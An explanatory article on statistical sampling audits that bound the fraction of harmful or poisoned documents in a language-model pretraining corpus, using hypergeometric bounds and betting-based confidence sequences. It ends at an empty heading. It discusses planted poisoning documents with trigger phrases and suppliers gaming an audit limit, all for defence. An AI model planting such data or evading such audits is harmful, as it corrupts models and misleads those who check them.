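# Bounding the fraction of harmful or poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus by sequential random audits

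## What a corpus audit measures

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a pretraining corpus, a collection of text that can run to billions of web pages, papers, books and code files. Some of that text is harmful, such as abuse, private data or instructions for making weapons, and attackers may have planted some of it. Because nobody can read the whole corpus, a corpus audit uses a random sample. An auditor reads the sampled documents and calculates how many harmful ones the rest could contain. The auditor can then report, for example, that at most 0.1% of the documents are harmful, with a stated limit on the probability of error. Election auditors use the same kind of mathematics to check vote counts from a sample of ballots.

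### Counting documents

An audit treats the corpus as a fixed list of N documents. K of them meet the audit's written definition of harmful or poisoned, and p = K/N is their fraction. The auditor knows N and wants to know K.

N depends on the stage at which an auditor samples the corpus, and p may too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus that began with 252.6 billion crawled web documents. Filtering for spam, length and language left 38.8 billion, removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Adding papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.97 billion documents, and the mix used to train the model contained 3.87 billion.

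The developers repeated their best-rated web pages up to seven times in training, so a harmful page among them can count once in a list of distinct documents and seven times in the training data. It is unclear which of these the published counts describe. The report presents them as counts of unique documents, yet gives 167 million code files for the pool and 526 million for the mix. The auditor therefore has to write down which list is being sampled, and whether copies count separately, before drawing any documents.

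Documents also vary greatly in length. In the corpus of *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, web documents run from 40 to 100,000 words, with a mean of 544 and a median of 330. Generated maths questions in one set average 18 words each, while old books in another average 69,000. Each set holds about 2 billion words, which makes roughly 110 million maths items and 28,000 books. A random draw is therefore about 4,000 times as likely to land on a maths item as on a book, although the two sets hold about the same amount of text. The corpus also holds code in three forms. One of them treats each source file as a document and another joins all the files of a repository into a single document, so a malicious file can be a whole document or a small part of one. If the harmful documents are long, a small p can go with a large share of harmful text. An auditor who wants to measure harmful text can divide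 the corpus into passages of equal length and count those instead, using the same mathematics.

### Harmful and poisoned documents

A harmful document meets the written definition of unwanted content, whether or not anyone planted it. A poisoned document is one that somebody planted to change how a model trained on it behaves, for instance to make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. A document can be both. An audit that works well for harmful documents can be nearly useless for poisoned ones.

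Harmful documents are common on the open web. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that about 2% of pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most corpora, contain sexually explicit material. At that rate, 1,000 random documents will include about 20 of them. Poisoning may take very few documents; about 250 have been enough in experiments. If 250 were among the 3.87 billion documents of the Olmo 3 mix, 1,000 random draws would have about one chance in 15,000 of including even one. The reader might also fail to recognise it, since a poisoned document need not look bad. Finding neither kind in 1,000 documents is therefore overwhelming evidence against a 2% share of explicit pages but almost no evidence against the presence of 250 poisoned documents.

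Planting can also happen in bulk. Altemir Marinas and colleagues put the 2024 output of the Moscow-based Pravda network at 3.6 million propaganda articles. If every one of them entered a corpus of 3.87 billion documents, they would make up about 0.09% of it, and 1,000 random draws would catch at least one with a probability of about 60%. For a given number of draws, this probability depends on K relative to N, regardless of the planter's intent.

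### Searching the whole corpus instead

An alternative to sampling is to index the entire corpus, as a search engine does, and look up every document that contains a known slur, chemical or false claim. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues did this for 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, in Italian, German, Swiss German and French, and most searches took milliseconds. A larger follow-up, *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens (word pieces) used to train the Swiss model Apertus. Building the index took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model.

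The FineWeb-2 paper argues that small samples can miss rare clusters of toxic documents. The follow-up says that samples are excellent for exploratory work, but that guaranteeing safety requires covering the full dataset. This is right for rare documents with known wording. If the auditor knows the trigger phrase of a poisoning attack, one search of the full dataset is more effective at finding the poisoned documents than any practical number of random draws.

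But a search only matches words, so someone still has to read the results to judge which documents are harmful. The follow-up counted more than 1.2 billion English documents with a term from a dictionary of abusive language, and many of the most common terms across languages were ordinary words such as "dying" and "killing". In the FineWeb project, a search for the insult "transtrender" returned the investment firm Transtrend, and the top result for "vaccines cause autism" was a page explaining that they do not.

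The reverse error is worse for an auditor, who never sees the harmful documents that lack the search term. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, measured how many relevant documents searches find, using a test collection of 301 queries. Searching for a query's key terms found 69.6% of the relevant documents on average. Adding synonyms and related terms from a language model raised this to 85.0%, but the figure for the worst tenth of queries was still only 45.4%, and each query matched millions of documents to find a couple of hundred relevant ones. These percentages could be calculated only because the test collection includes judgements of which documents are relevant. A training corpus has no such judgements, so an auditor can't tell from a search how many harmful documents it missed. A random sample can bound the harmful documents that nobody thought to look for, provided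 the reader recognises one on sight. An auditor with an index would sensibly use both methods, removing the harmful documents that searches find and then sampling the remainder.

### An urn of 1,000 balls

In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021) use an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red. If each ball represents a document and red means harmful, the corpus has N = 1,000 documents, of which K = 350 are harmful, so the harmful fraction is p = 0.35.

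In sampling with replacement, the auditor puts each ball back before drawing the next, so every draw has a 35% chance of being red, whatever came before. Some balls come up more than once, and after 1,000 draws about 368 will not have come up. In sampling without replacement, each ball stays out. If the first is red, the chance that the second is red falls to 349/999. If the first 500 include 200 red ones, the chance for the next is 150/500, or 30%. In general, after t draws with S hits, the next draw is a hit with probability (K − S)/(N − t). After the thousandth draw, the auditor knows K exactly.

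Audits sample documents without replacement because reading a document twice is a waste. In a large corpus, this hardly differs at first from sampling with replacement, since 3,000 draws with replacement from 3.87 billion documents have about a 0.1% chance of picking any document twice. The difference is considerable in a small corpus or a small part of a large one.

The formula for the next draw contains only K, N and the draws so far. This is the fixed-population model, in which the documents are fixed and only the order of drawing is random. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2026) also treats the sampling as the only source of randomness. The auditor therefore needs no assumption about how the corpus was made. The probabilities are the same whether the harmful documents are clustered on a few websites or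 an adversary who has read the audit plan placed each one by hand, as long as the list of documents is final before the draw and the adversary can neither predict nor influence the draw.

The random-sampling approach goes back to Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). According to Brewer's *The Second Controversy*, that paper attacked two statisticians, Gini and Galvani, who had hand-picked 29 of 214 Italian districts so that their averages almost exactly matched those of the whole country. A corpus auditor could similarly pick documents that match the corpus in language, topic and length. That sample would support no bound on the fraction of poisoned documents, because it could match the corpus in all three respects and still miss every poisoned document.

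### What an upper bound asserts

An upper confidence bound is a number U that the auditor computes from the labels so that, for any value of K, the probability that U is below K is at most alpha. Alpha is the error level, often 5%.

Suppose an auditor draws 50 balls at random, without replacement, from an urn of 1,000 balls that contains an unknown number of red ones. If none of the 50 is red, the auditor declares that the urn holds at most 56 red balls; otherwise the auditor declares nothing. If the urn holds 57 red balls, the declaration is false, but the auditor makes it only when all 50 draws miss the red balls, which happens 4.9% of the time. With more red balls, this happens less often, and with 56 or fewer, the declaration is true. So the rule leads to a false declaration at most 5% of the time, however many red balls the urn holds.

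The 5% is a property of the rule, set before the first draw. An urn's passing does not mean that it has at most 56 red balls with 95% probability. If a supplier's urns all hold 100 red balls, about one in 220 will pass, and the declaration will be false for every one that does.

In 1937 Neyman asked whether the stated probability applies to a particular interval once the sample is drawn, and answered "obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*). The statistician Bowley had already asked whether the method was a "confidence trick", since people want the chance that the true value lies within the limits. He said they instead learn that either the true value is within the limits or something improbable has happened. Many people still apply the probability to the particular interval. Lytsy, Johansson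 and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that calculating the probability that this particular corpus is clean requires a prior distribution, which adds assumptions about which values were likely before anyone looked. For a corpus, that means assuming how often its supplier delivers bad ones, and an auditor who does not trust the supplier has no good way to do so. A certificate, the audit's final statement that p or K is at most a given number at a given error level, should therefore be given Bowley's reading.

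### Reading one document at a time

The expense of an audit comes from reading documents. The web text of *K2-V2* alone comes to 3.5 trillion words, which would take one person about 120,000 working years to read at 240 words a minute. Sampling avoids nearly all of that reading, but each sampled document still takes a few minutes of someone's time or a call to a model. An auditor who commits to 3,000 documents in advance will sometimes have the answer long before reading them all. If the limit is 1% and 40 of the first 500 documents are harmful, the other 2,500 mostly confirm that the corpus has failed. If none of the first few hundred are harmful, the corpus could already pass the same limit. The auditor would rather check the result after each document and stop once the bound is low enough or the corpus has clearly failed.

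The urn rule does not allow this, because its 5% figure holds only if the analyst makes 50 draws and decides at the end. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas warn that classical tools easily give overconfident results when the analyst peeks at the data along the way. They want a bound that the analyst can recompute whenever new data arrive, use to decide whether to continue, and still trust after stopping.

An audit of this kind has four parts. The draw selects the next document at random. The label is the verdict of the reader, a person or a model, and a document labeled harmful is a hit. The bound is an upper limit on K, calculated from the hits and misses so far, and the stopping rule determines when the audit ends. The bound is the easiest part to get exactly right, at least when the auditor fixes the number of draws beforehand.

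## Bounds for a sample size fixed in advance

Suppose the auditor decides to read n documents, draws them at random without replacement, and does the statistics only after reading the last one. The number of hits, h, then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(h hits) = C(K, h) × C(N − K, n − h) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all possible samples of n documents, and the numerator counts those that contain h of the K harmful documents and n − h of the harmless ones. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) gives the example of a vendor with ten customers, seven of them satisfied, who asks five at random. There are 252 possible groups of five, and 21 contain only satisfied customers, so the vendor misses all three dissatisfied customers with probability 21/252, or 8.3%.

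George's example starts from a known number of unhappy customers. An auditor doesn't know the corresponding number, K, and has to use the formula to infer it from N, n and h.

### From hits to a bound on K

For each possible K, the auditor computes the probability of finding h hits or fewer. This probability falls as K grows, because a corpus with more harmful documents is less likely to give a low count. The exact upper bound is the largest K whose probability is above alpha.

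The probability that this bound is below the true K is at most alpha, for the same reason as with the urn rule. Let c be the largest count for which, at the true K, the probability of c or fewer hits is at most alpha. The bound is below K exactly when the audit finds c or fewer hits.

If none of 50 balls drawn from the urn of 1,000 is red, the calculation gives the same limit as before, 56 red balls. If one is red, the limit rises to 89.

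*Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2022) traces this kind of calculation to Clopper and Pearson, who used it in 1934 for the binomial distribution, which describes draws with replacement. Konijn and Buonaccorsi later applied it to the hypergeometric, and in 2015 a different Wang proved that one-sided intervals of minimum length exist. When the sample contains no red balls, no rule can improve on the exact bound. Suppose another rule sets the bound at 55 red balls after 50 draws with no red balls. If the urn holds 56, the sample will contain none, and the rule will be wrong, 5.2% of the time.

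Software often reports two-sided intervals, which also give a lower limit on K. The usual 95% interval assigns half of its 5% error to that lower limit, so it needs about 23% more clean documents than a one-sided bound to certify the same fraction. An auditor who only wants an upper limit should use the one-sided bound.

### When the sample is clean

With no hits, the formula becomes a simple product. The first draw misses every harmful document with probability 1 − p, and each later draw is a little less likely to miss because the pile has shrunk. The probability that all n draws miss is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, which is in turn at most e^(−np). Setting e^(−np) equal to alpha and solving for p gives the zero-hit rule:

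p ≤ ln(1/alpha) / n

At alpha = 5%, ln(1/alpha) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. In medicine, the same rule is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* addresses surgeons who report no deaths in their series of operations, and points out that a complication missing from a series can still happen. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. The same review warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. This is because 3/n is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so a corpus with no harmful documents gets the same 3/n as one whose harmful documents the sample happened to miss.

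To certify p ≤ 0.1% at alpha = 5%, the auditor needs (0.999)^n to be at most 0.05, which takes n = 2,995 documents, all of them clean. The size of the corpus hardly matters, and the required sample is the same for hundreds of millions of documents as for the 3.87 billion in the Olmo 3 mix.

Lowering the error level requires relatively few extra documents. For a limit of 0.1% on p, the audit needs 2,995 clean documents at the 5% error level, 4,603 at 1%, and 6,905 at 0.1%. Lowering the limit on p requires many more, because the number of documents grows in proportion to 1/p. Certifying a limit of 0.01% at the 5% error level takes 29,956 clean documents.

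### When the sample has a few hits

A plan that allows no harmful documents in the sample will fail many corpora that are under the limit. If the true fraction is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, a sample of 2,995 documents has a 45% chance of containing at least one harmful document. The auditor can fail fewer of these corpora by reading more documents and allowing one or two harmful ones.

The Poisson distribution gives the numbers. When harmful documents are rare and the sample is a tiny part of the corpus, the number of hits is very nearly Poisson with mean m = np:

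P(h hits) = e^(−m) × m^h / h!

The probability of at most one hit is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 5% at m = 4.744. At p = 0.1%, that means about 4,744 documents. For at most two hits, the auditor solves e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05 and gets m = 6.296, or about 6,296 documents.

| Hits allowed | Documents needed to certify 0.1% | Chance that a corpus at 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
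| 1 | 4,744 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,296 | 87% |
| 5 | 10,513 | 98% |

Each row is a valid plan if the auditor chooses it before starting. The best choice depends on how clean the auditor expects the corpus to be and how much it costs to read a document.

### Hoeffding's bound and rare events

Many people who want a confidence bound on an average reach for Hoeffding's inequality, which is short and works for any quantity with a known range. For labels of 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful), the probability that the sample fraction falls below the true fraction by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Hoeffding showed that this also holds without replacement. Setting the expression equal to alpha gives

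p ≤ h/n + √(ln(1/alpha) / (2n))

Hoeffding's bound is too loose for this job. With 3,000 clean documents and alpha = 5%, it gives 2.2%, while the exact bound is 0.1%. Certifying 0.1% with Hoeffding's bound takes about 1.5 million clean documents, 500 times as many as with the exact bound.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when harmful documents are rare because it uses only the range of the labels. It has to hold even for a corpus that is half harmful, where each label has variance 0.25. At p = 0.1% the variance p(1 − p) is about 0.001, some 250 times smaller, so the sample fraction varies far less than the bound allows for. The bound also shrinks too slowly, since reading four times as many clean documents halves Hoeffding's limit but cuts the exact limit to a quarter.

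George gives two forms of Hoeffding's inequality. The familiar e^(−2nε²) is a simplification of Hoeffding's original result, which is tighter but more awkward to use. For a clean sample, the tighter form reduces to (1 − p)^n, as in the zero-hit calculation. With one hit, it requires about 5,744 documents, against 4,744 for the exact bound, so most of the factor of 500 comes from the simplification.

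Bernstein's inequality also takes advantage of a small variance. Its main term is proportional to the standard deviation, and the range affects only a smaller term that shrinks like 1/n. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, compared the two types of bound on simulated populations of 10,000. Bernstein's was tighter when a tenth of the values were 1 and the rest 0, but it had no advantage when half were 1.

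An auditor can't use the true variance because it depends on the unknown p, so Bardenet and Maillard derive a version of the bound that estimates the variance from the sample. For 3,000 clean documents, the estimated variance is zero and only the smaller term remains, which gives a limit of about 0.68%. This is a third of Hoeffding's limit but nearly seven times the exact one, which doesn't require a variance estimate. Certifying 0.1% with this bound would take about 20,500 clean documents.

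### Corrections for a small corpus

Hoeffding's bound also ignores the corpus size N, so its margin of error stays above zero even when the auditor has read the whole corpus. Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, tightened the bound to account for the fraction sampled, by multiplying the quantity under the square root in the formula above by 1 − (n − 1)/N.

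For 3,000 documents out of 3.87 billion, the correction changes the limit by less than one part in a million. It matters when the auditor reads a large share of the list, as might happen with a small collection of books or a single website. Suppose the auditor reads 9,000 documents from a list of 10,000 and finds them all clean. Hoeffding's bound allows 129 harmful documents among the remaining 1,000, and Serfling's allows 40. The exact bound allows one, because if there were two, the auditor would have had only a 1% chance of missing both.

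When the auditor has read all N documents, Serfling's factor is still 1/N, so at alpha = 5% the bound allows for 1.22 harmful documents beyond those found, whatever the size of the corpus. For samples of more than half the corpus, Bardenet and Maillard replace the factor with (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), which is zero when n = N. George gets the same factor by applying Serfling's inequality to the unread documents, which are also a random sample of the corpus. Once the auditor has read more than half the corpus, the unread documents are the smaller sample, and applying the inequality to them gives a tighter bound.

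These corrections are useful when the reader gives each document a score, say a severity between 0 and 1, and the auditor wants to bound the average. Serfling's inequality and those of Bardenet and Maillard cover that case, which the hypergeometric distribution does not. Yes-or-no labels don't need the corrections, because the hypergeometric formula already includes N.

### How narrow can an interval be?

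Shekhar and Ramdas study whether there is a limit on how narrow a valid interval can be when sampling without replacement. Their answer covers any finite set of labels, such as harmful and harmless.

The argument compares two corpora with different harmful fractions. If a typical sample from the first could easily have come from the second, a valid interval computed from that sample must extend far enough to include the second corpus's fraction. Shekhar and Ramdas measure how easily this could happen with a rate function, a number I such that a sample of n documents with a given mix of labels has probability of roughly e^(−nI). One part of I measures how much the mix of labels in the sample differs from that in the corpus, and the other does the same for the unread documents. The second part is specific to sampling without replacement and becomes negligible when the sample is a tiny fraction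 of the corpus.

Shekhar and Ramdas's theorem applies to any method that is valid for every corpus. With probability at least 1 − alpha, such a method gives an interval at least half as wide as the range of fractions for which I is below about ln(1/(2 × alpha))/n. They suspect that the factor of one half comes from their proof method and could be removed.

The theorem applies in the "moderate accuracy regime", where alpha shrinks faster than any power of N as the corpus grows. The name is misleading for an auditor, because with two labels the conditions require alpha to be below 1/(4(N + 1)^9), which is about 10^−87 for the Olmo 3 mix. The theorem also requires N to exceed e^(1/(β(1 − β))), where β is the fraction of the corpus in the sample. For this mix, the auditor would have to read at least 184 million documents. An audit of a few thousand documents at alpha = 5% is far from meeting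 either condition.

They also construct an interval that nearly matches the limit in this regime. It is valid for any N, n and alpha, but it is too conservative in practice, as they acknowledge. If 3,000 documents sampled from the Olmo 3 mix are all clean, its upper end is about 4.4%, twice Hoeffding's bound. The work advances the theory of sampling without replacement, but it gives an auditor with yes-or-no labels no reason to switch from the exact hypergeometric bound.

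### What goes wrong when the auditor keeps looking

All of these calculations assume that the auditor chose n beforehand. An auditor who plans to read 2,995 documents, hoping for no hits, might find one and read on to 4,744, where one hit is acceptable, then continue to 6,296 if a second hit turns up. Each of these tests has a 5% error level on its own, but using them one after another raises the overall error level above 5%.

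Suppose the number of harmful documents in a large corpus is one more than 0.1% of the total, so a certificate that at most 0.1% are harmful would be false. The extra document has a negligible effect on the probabilities, so the calculation can use p = 0.001. The auditor expects 2.995 hits in the first 2,995 documents, 1.749 in the next 1,749 and 1.552 in the last 1,552. The hit counts in the three batches are very nearly independent Poisson variables.

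The corpus passes the first check if the first batch has no hits. The probability is e^(−2.995), or 5.00%.

To pass for the first time at the second check, it must have at least one hit in the first batch and at most one in the first two batches together. The only way is one hit followed by none:

2.995 × e^(−2.995) × e^(−1.749) = 2.995 × e^(−4.744) = 2.61%

To pass for the first time at the third check, the corpus must have failed the second, so it has at least two hits by then, and the third check allows no more than two. The last batch must therefore be clean. The two hits either fall one in each of the first two batches or both in the first. They can't both be in the second, because the corpus would then have passed the first check. The probability is

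(2.995 × 1.749 + 2.995²/2) × e^(−6.296) = 9.723 × e^(−6.296) = 1.79%

The auditor stops at the first pass, so these outcomes are mutually exclusive and we can add their probabilities. The total is 5.00% + 2.61% + 1.79% = 9.4%, nearly double the stated error level. It is less than 15% because the checks share documents, so a sample that passes one check is likely to pass the others.

A fourth check at 7,754 documents, with up to three hits allowed, would bring the total probability of a false certificate to about 10.8%. Each further check adds less, but if the corpus were endless and the auditor kept checking at the 5% level, the total would approach 100%, because a running count eventually deviates from its expected value by any fixed number of standard deviations.

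The problem is worst for corpora close to the limit. At p = 0.2%, the three checks together pass the corpus only 0.3% of the time. But a certificate has to hold for every corpus, and a supplier who knows the limit has an incentive to deliver a corpus just over it.

One of the inequalities above still holds if the auditor reads more documents than planned. Bardenet and Maillard prove their version of Serfling's bound for the sample average at n and at all later sample sizes simultaneously. An auditor who planned to read 3,000 documents may therefore continue and use the later average, as long as the margin of error stays at the 2.2 percentage points calculated for 3,000. The main reason to keep reading is to reduce that margin, but recalculating it at each new sample size would invalidate the guarantee.

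The auditor could also divide the 5% among the three checks. The probability of a false certificate is then at most 5% in total, but the first check needs 4,093 clean documents instead of 2,995. The auditor also has to choose the division before the audit starts, and checking after every document would mean spreading the same 5% over thousands of checks.

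## Bounds that stay valid whenever the audit stops

To check after every document, the auditor needs a bound whose chance of ever being wrong during the entire audit is at most 5%. One way to get it is to treat the audit as a betting game. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets, document by document, that the corpus is cleaner than the limit. If the corpus is over the limit, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units.

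### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of sets C_1, C_2 and so on, one for each document read, such that

P(K is in C_t for every t) ≥ 1 − alpha

C_t is the set of values of K that the auditor has not ruled out after checking t documents, and its largest member is the upper limit on K at that point. A fixed-sample bound gives the same assurance only for a single t chosen beforehand.

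Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that this definition is equivalent to requiring that the set contain K with probability at least 1 − alpha when the auditor stops, whatever rule based on the results determines when that is. If the probability that at least one set in the sequence excludes K were above alpha, stopping at the first such set would violate this second condition too.

The auditor can also keep the lowest limit reached so far, even if a later run of hits gives a higher one. This is valid because if every set contains K, their overlap does too.

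### Ville's inequality

A test martingale for a hypothesis is a running score that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, the score's expected next value equals its present value. The score is like the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis at fair odds and cannot borrow. If the odds are fair or worse, so that the expected next value is at most the present one, statisticians call the score a test supermartingale.

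In his 1939 thesis, the mathematician Jean Ville proved that for either kind of score W_t, if the hypothesis is true,

P(W_t ≥ 1/alpha for some t) ≤ alpha

*Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (Hendriks, 2018) gives a short proof that the gambler's wealth reaches 1/alpha with probability at most alpha. Let q be the probability of reaching 1/alpha, and suppose the gambler quits on first reaching it. Quitting early cannot turn a fair game into a favourable one, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. The gambler has at least 1/alpha with probability q, and at least zero otherwise, so the expected wealth is at least q/alpha. Therefore q/alpha ≤ 1, and q is at most alpha.

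The ban on borrowing is essential because a gambler with unlimited credit could make money at fair odds almost every time by doubling the stake after each loss until they won.

The audit tests the hypothesis that the corpus is over the limit. The auditor issues a certificate only if wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the corpus is over the limit, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The inequality covers every moment at which the auditor could stop, so it holds whatever the reason for stopping or continuing.

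### The bet, document by document

To certify that the corpus holds fewer than K0 harmful documents, the auditor bets against the hypothesis that K is at least K0. Before each draw, the auditor works out how likely a hit would be if K were exactly K0:

m_t = (K0 − hits so far) / (N − draws so far)

This is the earlier formula for the next draw, with K0 replacing the unknown K. In the urn of 1,000 balls with K0 = 57, its value starts at 5.7% and rises to 57/951, or 6.0%, if the first 49 balls are all green.

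The auditor then chooses a number lambda_t, draws a document, and sets X_t to 1 for a hit and 0 for a clean document. Wealth is multiplied by

1 − lambda_t × (X_t − m_t)

A clean document increases wealth and a hit reduces it. If K = K0, the expected value of X_t is m_t, so the expected multiplier is 1. If K is larger than K0, the probability of a hit exceeds m_t and the auditor loses wealth on average. Wealth is therefore a test supermartingale whenever K is at least K0. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) develops this process for sampling with and without replacement. Sampling without replacement differs only in that m_t must be updated after every draw.

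The whole procedure is short:

1. Fix N, K0 and alpha. Set wealth to 1.
2. Calculate m_t. If it is zero, the audit has already found K0 harmful documents, so stop without a certificate. If it is above 1, too few unread documents remain for K to reach K0, so certify.
3. Choose lambda_t between 0 and 1/(1 − m_t).
4. Draw a document at random from the unread ones and label it.
5. Multiply wealth by 1 − lambda_t(X_t − m_t).
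6. If wealth is at least 1/alpha, certify that K is at most K0 − 1. Otherwise go back to step 2, or give up.

The upper limit on lambda_t prevents wealth from becoming negative. The stake, lambda_t(1 − m_t), is easier to interpret than lambda_t because it is the share of wealth the auditor loses if the next document is a hit.

The auditor may change the stake before every draw, using anything known at that point. Hendriks lets the stake depend on the time and money left, and even on the investigator's "mental condition". But the auditor must set the stake before learning anything about the next document. If the auditor sees a suspicious web address at the top of the queue and lowers the stake, the game is no longer fair.

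To get a confidence sequence, the auditor plays a separate game for every possible K0, using the same labels in each. After t documents, C_t contains every K0 for which wealth has stayed below 1/alpha. If the stake is also the same in every game, wealth is higher for larger K0, so a computer can find the upper limit by trying a few dozen values.

### Staking everything on a clean document

The most aggressive strategy bets all of the auditor's wealth on each document by setting lambda_t = 1/(1 − m_t). A clean document then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m_t), and a harmful or poisoned one reduces it to zero.

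After n clean documents, wealth is the product of the fractions

(N − i) / (N − i − K0), for i = 0 to n − 1

This equals C(N, n)/C(N − K0, n), which is one divided by the hypergeometric probability of drawing n clean documents when K = K0. So wealth reaches 1/alpha exactly when that probability falls to alpha, and the all-in bet gives the same limit as the exact zero-hit bound. In the urn, wealth against K0 = 57 is 19.1 after 49 green balls and 20.3 after 50, so the certified upper limit after 50 green balls is 56 red balls.

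An auditor who has found no hits can therefore recompute the exact bound after every draw without increasing the error. The repeated checks in the previous section raised the error to 9.4% only because the auditor continued after a hit.

Hendriks found the same agreement for independent draws, and also the same weakness, which is that wealth stays at zero after a single hit. The all-in audit therefore succeeds exactly as often as the fixed plan that allows no hits, which is about 55% of the time when the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.02%.

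An auditor who has lost all the money may not start again with a fresh unit, because two separate attempts at the 5% level would together have an almost 10% chance of passing a corpus whose harmful fraction is exactly at the limit. According to Hendriks, a gambler who changes to a new game must carry over only what is left from the old one.

### A moderate bet

An auditor who stakes less can survive a hit. Hendriks (2021), in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables*, a longer treatment under the same title, derives the best constant stake for yes-or-no labels and independent draws:

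stake = (limit − true rate) / limit

For a limit of 0.1% and an expected rate of 0.02%, the bet is 80% of current wealth. Each clean document then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.8 × 0.001/0.999, or about 1.0008, and each hit multiplies it by 0.2. If the corpus has billions of documents, m_t barely moves from 0.1% during the audit, so these multipliers also hold for sampling without replacement.

Each audited document multiplies wealth by some factor, so the auditor can track the logarithm of wealth by addition. Without a hit, wealth reaches 20 after ln(20)/ln(1.0008008) documents, which rounds up to 3,743. A hit divides wealth by five, and the auditor then needs ln(5)/ln(1.0008008), or about 2,011, more clean documents to make up the loss.

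The average length of the audit follows from the average growth of the logarithm per document:

0.9998 × ln(1.0008008) + 0.0002 × ln(0.2) = 0.000478

Dividing ln(20) by this gives about 6,300 documents. Audit lengths vary widely around that average. At a true rate of 0.02%, 47% of audits finish at 3,743 documents with no hits, another 24% at about 5,750 after one hit, and 12% at about 7,770 after two. The rest take longer, but nearly all finish eventually.

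The all-in auditor either certifies a corpus sooner than the moderate bettor or never certifies it. If the auditor can check exactly 6,296 documents, a fixed plan that allows up to two hits passes 87% of these corpora, compared with the 71% that the moderate bet has certified by then. But under the fixed plan, the auditor cannot validly continue after a failure, or stop early when no hits have turned up.

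The audit takes longer because it has to spread its 5% risk of a false certificate over all the times at which it might stop. If the corpus is exactly at the limit, the chance of a false certificate is about 2.4% after 3,743 clean documents and about 1.2% after a single hit. Later stopping times account for the rest.

The test uses almost all of its allowed 5% error. Ville's inequality is exact only if wealth never jumps past 1/alpha, which is 20 here. The last clean document can take wealth at most 0.08% past 20, so by a result of Hendriks the true error for a corpus at the limit is between 4.99% and 5%. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, increase the bets slightly whenever such a jump is possible. In their simulations with normally distributed data, this reduced the sample size by 3.4% to 11.8%. They give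 an exact formula for yes-or-no draws without replacement, but the reduction there was small, and it would be almost zero in a large corpus with a low limit.

### When the auditor guesses the wrong rate

The 80% stake depends on a guess that the true rate is 0.02%. A wrong guess does not affect the error level, but it can make the audit much longer. This table gives the results for several stakes against a limit of 0.1%:

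| Stake | Documents needed if all are clean | Extra clean documents per hit | Average reads at a true rate of 0.02% | True rate above which wealth tends to shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,987 | 1,385 | 8,300 | 0.072% |
| 80% | 3,743 | 2,011 | 6,300 | 0.050% |
| 90% | 3,327 | 2,557 | 6,800 | 0.039% |
| 100% | 2,995 | cannot recover | may never finish | 0% |

As the last column shows, an auditor who stakes 80% on every document will probably lose money on a corpus with a true rate of 0.06% and may never certify it, even though that rate is well under the limit. A 50% stake would work, but slowly. Even at a true rate of 0.05%, where 50% is the best stake, the audit takes about 19,500 documents on average.

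Hendriks simulated the same trade-off at higher rates, with a limit of 5% and a true rate of 2%. Over 1,000 simulated audits per stake, the audits averaged 516 documents with a 20% stake, 246 with a 60% stake, which is the best in theory, and 358 with an 80% stake.

An auditor with no good guess can divide the starting money evenly among all stakes from 0 to 100% and let each portion grow or shrink separately. The total is still a test martingale, because a sum of fair games is a fair game. The portion with the best stake eventually makes up most of the total as those with unsuitable stakes shrink. Hendriks proves that, with endless independent draws, this mixture certifies any corpus under the limit with probability 1. Against a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 4,500 clean documents, compared with 3,743 for the 80% stake.

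Another solution is to adjust the stake as the labels come in. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) uses ALPHA, a method Stark designed for elections. Before each draw, the auditor estimates the true rate instead of choosing a stake directly. If the estimate is q, the stake is (m_t − q)/m_t.

The estimate starts as a guess and depends more on the data as the audit proceeds. Suppose the auditor starts with a guess of 0.02% and gives it the weight of 10,000 documents containing two hits. If the first 5,000 real documents contain three hits, the estimate becomes 5/15,000, or 0.033%, and the stake falls from 80% to 67%. ALPHA also keeps the estimate on the favourable side of m_t so that the auditor never bets in the wrong direction.

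### A prior that cannot break the guarantee

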